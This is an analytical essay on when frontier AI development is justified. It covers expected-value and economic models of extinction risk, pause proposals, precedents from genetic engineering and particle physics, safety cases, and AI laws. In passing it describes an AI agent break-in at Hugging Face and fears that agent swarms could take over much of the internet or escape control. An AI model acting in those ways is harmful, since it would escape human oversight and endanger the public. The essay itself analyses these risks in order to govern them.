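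AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their systems, which let OpenAI limit the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in to one week. A developer can produce this evidence more easily than the public can extract it. But the developer has an interest in the answer, so someone else has to check the evidence.

The two defaults also lead to different mistakes. Under the precautionary default, a government may wrongly delay a project, which it can approve later, though people may die waiting. Under the permissive default, it may wrongly allow a project that it can sometimes withdraw, as with a faulty pacemaker, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. So it makes sense to use the permissive default where people can undo the harm and the precautionary default where they can't. Software that recognises diseased crops would go ahead, while a developer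 would have to make a case before publishing a model that is very good at hacking.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle holds that a risk of serious harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective environmental protection. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

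The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and holding back a drug until its safety is certain leaves patients untreated. He thought people miss this because they focus on one hazard, often a new or vivid one, and forget the hazards of the alternative. If AI might cure cancer, the principle forbids delaying AI as well as building it.

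This objection defeats the principle as a complete rule for making decisions, but it does much less damage to the weak version, which only denies governments an excuse. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the precautions do not cost too much. That narrower rule requires comparing the worst outcomes. If people delay AI, the worst likely outcome is that they go on dying of what kills them now, whereas some researchers think that building AI could kill everyone. Langford would object that civilisation may destroy itself without AI, but he spread that danger over ten thousand years.

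### Now, later or never

A reviewer who finds risks on every side has to weigh them. Expected value is the usual method, and for AI it means comparing three options. Let *W* be the value of the human future without advanced AI, *B* the extra value if AI goes well, and *D* the value lost by waiting. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if people build now, and *q* the chance if they build later. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected values are:

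- **Build now:** (1 − *p*) × (*W* + *B*)
- **Build later:** (1 − *q*) × (*W* + *B* − *D*)
- **Never build:** *W*

Suppose *W* is 100 points and *B* is 50. If the benefits arrive evenly over a century, each year of delay costs half a point, so a two-year delay costs 1. Suppose also that the delay cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Building now is worth 0.90 × 150, or 135 points. Building later is worth 0.95 × 149, or about 141.6, and never building is worth 100. The answer changes with the assumptions:

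| What changes | Now | Later | Never | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135 | 141.6 | 100 | Later |
| The risk is 50% now and 40% later | 75 | 89.4 | 100 | Never |
| The risk is 1% now and 0.5% later | 148.5 | 148.3 | 100 | Now |
| AI adds only 5 points | 94.5 | 99.7 | 100 | Never |
| The delay cuts the risk only to 9.5% | 135 | 134.8 | 100 | Now |
| Cutting the risk to 5% takes 20 years | 135 | 133 | 100 | Now |

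With the original benefits, building now is better than never building as long as the risk is below one third. But a two-year delay is better than building now even if it lowers the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. It is therefore much easier to show that AI is worth building than that it is worth building immediately.

These numbers are invented, and anyone can choose others to get the answer they want. The calculation is still useful because two people who disagree can use it to find which number they disagree about. But it leaves out who bears the risk, which was the panel's reason for refusing human implants of the plutonium heart.

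### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept for the sake of economic growth. He imagines that people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year it runs, it raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says the risk figure is "completely made up".

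He compares money with lives using what Americans seem willing to pay for safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his model, people should keep the AI running as long as this multiple is smaller than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, a ratio of 10 here. The multiple starts at 6, so they should switch the AI on. As they get richer, extra money matters less and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises, and they should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches 10.

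How quickly the value of a year of life rises as people get richer depends on their taste for risk, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, doubling a person's income always adds the same satisfaction, however rich the person already is. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c* when gamma is 1 and 7*c* − 1 when gamma is 2. With gamma at 1, the value reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich as now, which takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With gamma at 2, it reaches 10 when they are 57 per cent richer, which takes four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

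If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio falls to 5, below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, however willing they are to take risks. Experts cannot reliably tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

In a second model, everyone faces the risk once, when the AI starts. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, compared with an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year without AI:

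| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is 2, infinite wealth barely helps because satisfaction can never exceed 7 on Jones's scale. It is 6 today, and ordinary growth would close much of the gap. The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. If AI halved the death rate, people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100, and it would make little difference to each of them whether the risk of death came from cancer or AI.

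In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or extreme loss of power was 10 per cent. On Jones's figures, for a gamma of 2 or 3, that risk is too high if AI only makes people rich, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespan. His case for taking such a risk therefore depends on medical gains, and a company that justifies a dangerous project by the wealth it will create is using the weaker argument.

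Jones acknowledges that his analysis leaves out research that might make AI safer and the option of delaying AI until it does. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents all later generations from existing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a risk that grows as AI produces more and finds, much as Jones does, that the acceptable risk depends on how risk-averse people are. When gamma, the measure of risk aversion, is above 1, a planner should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast the economy would grow.

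### Longer lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, has since made the medical argument for building it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes.

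He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds are now. At a 20-year-old's death rate, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would then increase the average person's expected remaining years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

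Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, it is best to launch once the risk falls below

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the speed at which research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, and people would launch with a risk of nearly 19 per cent.

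That result depends heavily on a simplification. To give everyone a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, whatever their age. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. Death rates are low now because many people are young. With the real death rate, the same formula gives a launch risk of about 6 per cent, and the best delay grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

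The calculation also adds up years without regard to who gets them. If a superintelligence killed 97 per cent of people and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, but hardly anyone would call that a success. The comparison with surgery has a related weakness, since a heart patient agrees to the operation, while a superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone at once, including healthy people who had refused.

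Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. An elderly head of an AI company may therefore accept a risk that would be foolish for his grandchildren.

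*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations, whose existence would be at stake, and states that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. One commenter on the paper expected people to quote it in favour of speed anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 and worried about not reaching 65, called the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

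### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Some critics reject this kind of arithmetic because a tiny probability of vast harm can outweigh everything else. Suppose somebody claims that a new spell-checker has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity, and that humanity's future would otherwise contain ten thousand trillion lives. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so by this arithmetic nobody may release the spell-checker. Anyone could block any project by imagining a large enough future. The developer could reply, with as much evidence, that the spell-checker has the same chance of saving humanity.

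A reviewer can fairly ignore a probability that rests on no evidence and no account of how the harm would happen. Ignoring every probability below a fixed threshold works less well, because a thousand projects with a one-in-a-million risk each carry a combined risk of about one in a thousand.

But the usual estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. Even if the true risk were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about 800,000 of the eight billion people alive now, without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has good grounds for any of these estimates. If they are right, we should distrust low estimates as much as high ones. The shuttle managers' estimate of one in 100,000 had no good grounds either, and it made people less careful.

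### What an extra year or two would buy

Under most of the assumptions in the expected-value table, the choice between developing AI now and later depends on what people do with a delay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this his main argument for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for research on making AI behave as intended.

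He had not thought so in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively. Studying them for such dangers, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His other reasons for changing his mind were AI's growing part in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

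In November, Amodei objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that developers and governments can change the odds by how carefully they build and test AI. If he is right, *p* and *q* depend partly on their choices, and a delay that nobody uses for safety work lowers the risk very little.

Bostrom gives a related reason for pausing late. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a human-level system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. So he would move quickly until then and pause for months, or perhaps a few years, before releasing it widely. Amodei wants to slow down earlier, because he thinks current models are already worth studying and the next ones may arrive too quickly.

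Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 124 million in two years, or around 1.5 per cent of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths from its first day, Amodei's two-year delay would save lives overall only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. In practice the threshold is lower, because new medicines have to be tested and manufactured. Amodei himself expects AI to take five to ten years to cure most major diseases.

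Another argument for adopting AI slowly does not involve extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that raises productivity in many parts of the economy but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the harm over time, and some of it may be hard to reverse, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually and speed up later. In the published version, they add that if the harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the danger also grows faster and there is more to gain from learning about it first.

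Companies would adopt AI too fast if they did not have to pay for all the harm it did. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively propose taxing machine learning and limiting its use in particular industries. That is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to regulate uses than to Amodei's wish to slow the most advanced research.

The case against slowing is partly practical. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

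- People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- Work might move to less careful countries, or into military projects that the rules exempt.
- Chips and methods might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- Governments might build a system of surveillance to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

Most of these are objections to a badly designed pause, and some apply much less to a company that uses up part of its own lead to test a system more carefully.

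Other critics think Amodei's plan would slow AI progress too little. He has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants a pause now while governments negotiate a longer slowdown. If he is right about the time needed, an extra year or two would achieve much less than Amodei hopes.

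### If rivals will build it anyway

Amodei rejects a full stop because he believes authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first. Anthropic takes the same position, holding that democracies must lead in developing AI and set the rules for it. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

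The points from the earlier example can test this argument. Suppose a rival will build AI now whatever others do, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a second country joins in, both hurry and the risk rises to 15 per cent. Even if the second country were sure to win, joining would be worth 0.85 × 150, or 127.5 points. If the rival's success brought the same benefits to everyone, staying out would be worth 0.9 × 150, or 135, so the second country should stay out. But if the rival would use AI to dominate others, the second country might value the rival's success at 20 points instead of 50. Staying out would then be worth 0.9 × 120, or 108, and the second country should join. In this example, joining makes sense only if the second country values the rival's success at less than about 42 points.

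So a country is not justified in building AI just because a rival will. It also needs evidence that the rival would use AI much worse, and that joining the race would not add too much risk. If both countries could trust each other to wait two years, each would get 141.6 points, which is better than any of these outcomes.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei's own fears include swarms of armed drones and a global dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. An American government with the same technology could misuse it too. People who cite a rival as their reason for building AI also may not stop if the rival does. Fear of a German bomb persuaded many physicists to join the Manhattan Project, but when it became clear in 1944 that Germany had given up on building one, Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave for that reason.

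The length of a safe delay depends on the size of the lead. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors. Lifland says the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years he considers necessary, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be essential. The first reactions to Amodei's September essay were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

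Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It may help them handle an accident, but it does not let either check whether the other has slowed down.

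## What a justification in advance has to contain

A delay is only useful if someone has decided what developers must show before they continue. Biologists and physicists have had to make this decision several times. Companies and governments only began to make it in earnest for frontier AI in 2026.

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into them.

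Researchers apparently kept to the request, although nobody had come to harm and it had no legal force. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The least risky could be done on an ordinary laboratory bench, while others needed sealed cabinets or special laboratories. Some work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow but private companies did not.

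Genetic engineering researchers had to show that their containment suited the experiment, which they could do even though nobody could quantify the risk. They did not have to prove that genetic engineering was safe.

The arrangement's weakness was that most of the people at Asilomar wanted to do the research themselves. They also left biological weapons and genetic changes to human beings off the agenda. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study them. No molecular biologist sat on the board. After months of hearings, the board let the work go ahead with a few more precautions than the NIH required.

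The feared epidemics never came. Later studies suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria could not easily become dangerous, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. AI developers can copy the graded precautions and isolate a model, but they have no established way to build an equivalent of the weakened bacterium, a model that cannot run anywhere else.

### Dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for a year. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a worker had found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom, the American government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

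The NIH then commissioned a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department introduced a special review. Applicants had to show that the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, that no safer method would answer the question equally well, that the likely benefits justified the risks, and that the work was ethically justifiable. This review is probably the closest thing in American science to a special justification, since it examines the benefits, safeguards and ethics of one kind of research.

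But a demanding test achieves little if the funder can exempt almost every project from it, and very few projects faced this one. NIH staff chose which proposals to send to the review panel, and in the first few years they sent only three. They decided that a grant for bat coronavirus research, which partly funded work in Wuhan, did not need the panel's review.

In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Donald Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline, so some researchers had to stop work without knowing what evidence would allow them to start again, as also happened in the 2014 pause.

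### Particle colliders

In 1999 a letter in *Scientific American* asked whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a black hole. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine that fear and two others. One was that a collision might tip empty space into a different state and destroy everything in it. The other was that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

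Their most accessible argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, used similar reasoning for its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and again in 2008. The argument had a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at enormous speed, whereas a collider might create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano filled the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast particles and have survived for a very long time.

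The laboratories commissioned these reviews themselves, though CERN asked outside scientists to check the 2008 report. No regulator had to approve either collider, and courts in the United States and Germany dismissed lawsuits to stop the larger one. Both colliders have run without disaster.

One team of reviewers calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven was below 1 in 50 million, and treated this as reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent objected to this reasoning in 2004. With six billion people then alive, that limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and no ethics committee would approve an ordinary experiment on those terms. The team also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower, but Kent was right that the limit alone didn't show the risk was acceptable.

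| Field | What prompted the review | What researchers had to show | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own worries, 1971–74 | Containment suited to each experiment | Scientists, then the NIH; residents in Cambridge | Work resumed; rules later relaxed |
| Dangerous pathogens | Ferret experiments and laboratory accidents | Benefits that justify the risk, and no safer method | A government panel that saw few projects | Work resumed in 2017; a new suspension in 2025 |
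| Particle colliders | Public fear of a global disaster | That nature had already run the experiment safely | Physicists chosen by the laboratories | Both machines ran |

AI developers cannot use the physicists' argument, because frontier models have no natural precedent. The biologists' approach fits AI better. It also suggests that reviewers should judge particular experiments, since both pauses in biology stopped some experiments and let the rest of the field continue.

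### Licences as a matter of routine

Other industries already have to prove safety in advance. In 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring drug companies to show that new medicines are safe. Since 1962 they have also had to show that the medicines work. Manufacturers of large airliners have to show that any failure likely to cause a crash is "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flying hours.

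Advance proof can therefore be an ordinary standard. Asking AI companies to demonstrate safety before they sell a model is asking for what society already requires of a new blood-pressure pill or an artificial heart. How permissive the ordinary standard is depends on which industry is used for comparison, though its supporters often assume that it is permissive.

They can reply that a licence covers sale and use rather than research. A chemist may invent molecules without the FDA's permission, but a company has to satisfy the agency before giving one to the first volunteer, because that is when the research could hurt somebody. The same rule would let AI developers experiment freely on isolated computers but require them to make a case before running capable agents that might reach other people's machines. By that standard, the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were closer to a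 drug trial than to laboratory chemistry.

Licensing also fails if the judge is too close to the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### Safety cases

Regulators certify airliners against detailed rules, but nobody could write a complete set of rules for a one-off oil platform or a nuclear plant, so regulators often ask the operator for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain required one for every offshore platform after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to list the hazards, explain how it controls each one and supply evidence that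 the controls work.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for AI because developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted the idea as an aim. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour.

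卜 reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines require documents covering how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it, and watches for trouble. An employee from another team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. OpenAI says it is putting the guidelines into practice internally.

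Several of these rules would have helped in past disasters. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers at Morton Thiokol overruled their engineers, and an automatic pause might have ended OpenAI's own July tests weeks earlier. The dissent report has a mathematical justification as well. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small risk estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. If *a* is the chance that the argument is sound, the total risk is

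*a* × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − *a*) × (risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the estimated chance of an escape in a safety case is one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in a hundred. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so having a colleague look hard for mistakes could change the total far more than a better firewall would.

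A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. An AI company that has spent billions on a model will also be tempted to assume that it is safe.

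A training run is easier to justify than a release because the company controls the computers and knows what the model is supposed to do on them, but harder because the model's abilities may change during the run. OpenAI dealt with this sensibly in August, when it held back its largest planned run and tested its safeguards on smaller ones first. This was similar to the approach biologists took at Asilomar.

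### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Before safety cases, the main safeguard was a company's promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that leading developers had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal bodies made these decisions. At Google DeepMind, for example, company safety councils would review and approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold.

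OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how such a promise works. OpenAI defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the top tier for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the risk left after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI will not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

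OpenAI has also treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which is a strength. But OpenAI does not attach a number to "acceptable", and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The framework covers released models but only some risks from models inside the company, where the worst incident of 2026 began. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework goes further than the law requires, so nobody can compel the company to keep the parts that go beyond the law.

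Companies have changed such promises when keeping them became inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In August, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules as its models approached a "critical" level for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

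It is reasonable to revise a threshold when evidence improves. The NIH relaxed its guidelines because experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. Anthropic's change had more to do with what its rivals might do, which may be a good reason to keep going but isn't evidence that the work has become safer. OpenAI's revision at least included tighter controls on its research systems. A reviewer should ask what kind of reason a company has for any change, and whether it gave that reason before or after the model reached the old limit.

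OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic later delayed initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Both companies acted voluntarily, so another company could have ignored the same warnings.

### A limit that rivals could share

OpenAI has proposed a shared limit for AI, like the radiation limit that the panel applied to the plutonium heart. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to promise not to cross common limits until they get better at monitoring their models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made this a company proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes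 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The proposed unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would score 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

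Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −2,000 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2), or 7.4. If the second divides it into 1,500, its perplexity is exp(1.33), or 3.8, which looks much better. Developers could solve this by dividing by the number of letters instead, but they would also have to agree on the passage and keep it out of everyone's training data.

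InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that Pachocki admits the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from its internal code. OpenAI also does not say who would enforce the limits.

A more basic difference is that the radiation dose measured the harm reaching a patient's spouse, whereas perplexity measures something that may or may not lead to harm. A model with a modest score could still do damage if its developer connected it carelessly to the internet. Perplexity might work quite well for deciding when a developer must produce a safety case, but it cannot show whether the case is any good.

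### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished, but it does not need permission to train or release the model.

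American AI law comes mostly from the states. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. The state can therefore partly enforce a company's voluntary promises once they are published, though the company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

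Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the means to check them. They see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and they warn that California will need to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. The warning seems justified. The state mostly defines reportable incidents by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a developer might argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't count.

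New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than the largest companies earn in an hour. Similar rules take effect in Illinois on the same date, and the state will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

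China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public, though the assessment mostly covers what the chatbot may say.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with officials to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

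| Measure | Binding? | Before or during training | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Notice that a large model is coming | Risk assessment and safety documents | Incident reports; the Commission can order withdrawal |
| California | Yes | Summaries of risk from internal use | Public report on the model | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | From January 2027 | No approval needed | Public report on the model | Incident reports within 72 hours |
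| Illinois | From January 2027 | No approval needed | Rules similar to California's | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| Company thresholds | Only where a law enforces them | Varies by company | Company decides | Company monitors use |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | No | Company leaders review the case | Not their purpose | Company publishes findings on serious incidents |
| White House accord | No | Controls on what models can access | No approval needed | Audits and board review |

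No government in the table requires developers to get approval for a training run, and federal proposals would change this little. The draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would require outside evaluators to review each large developer regularly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The burden of proof would stay with the government, as it does for household products such as toasters. The FDA, by contrast, can withhold approval until a drug company produces better evidence.

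### Who checks the evidence

Several of these schemes depend on outside auditors, and few people are qualified to do the job. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September California created a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares the future auditors to accounting firms. The accounting model also carries a risk, because companies pay their own accountants. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

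Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the body could exclude smaller competitors from writing the rules.

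A standards body run by three companies would resemble Asilomar, where the people who understood the risk also wanted to do the work. Asilomar produced good rules, and the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. But the standards body would have no similar power over other companies, or over its own founders if they left.

### Consent

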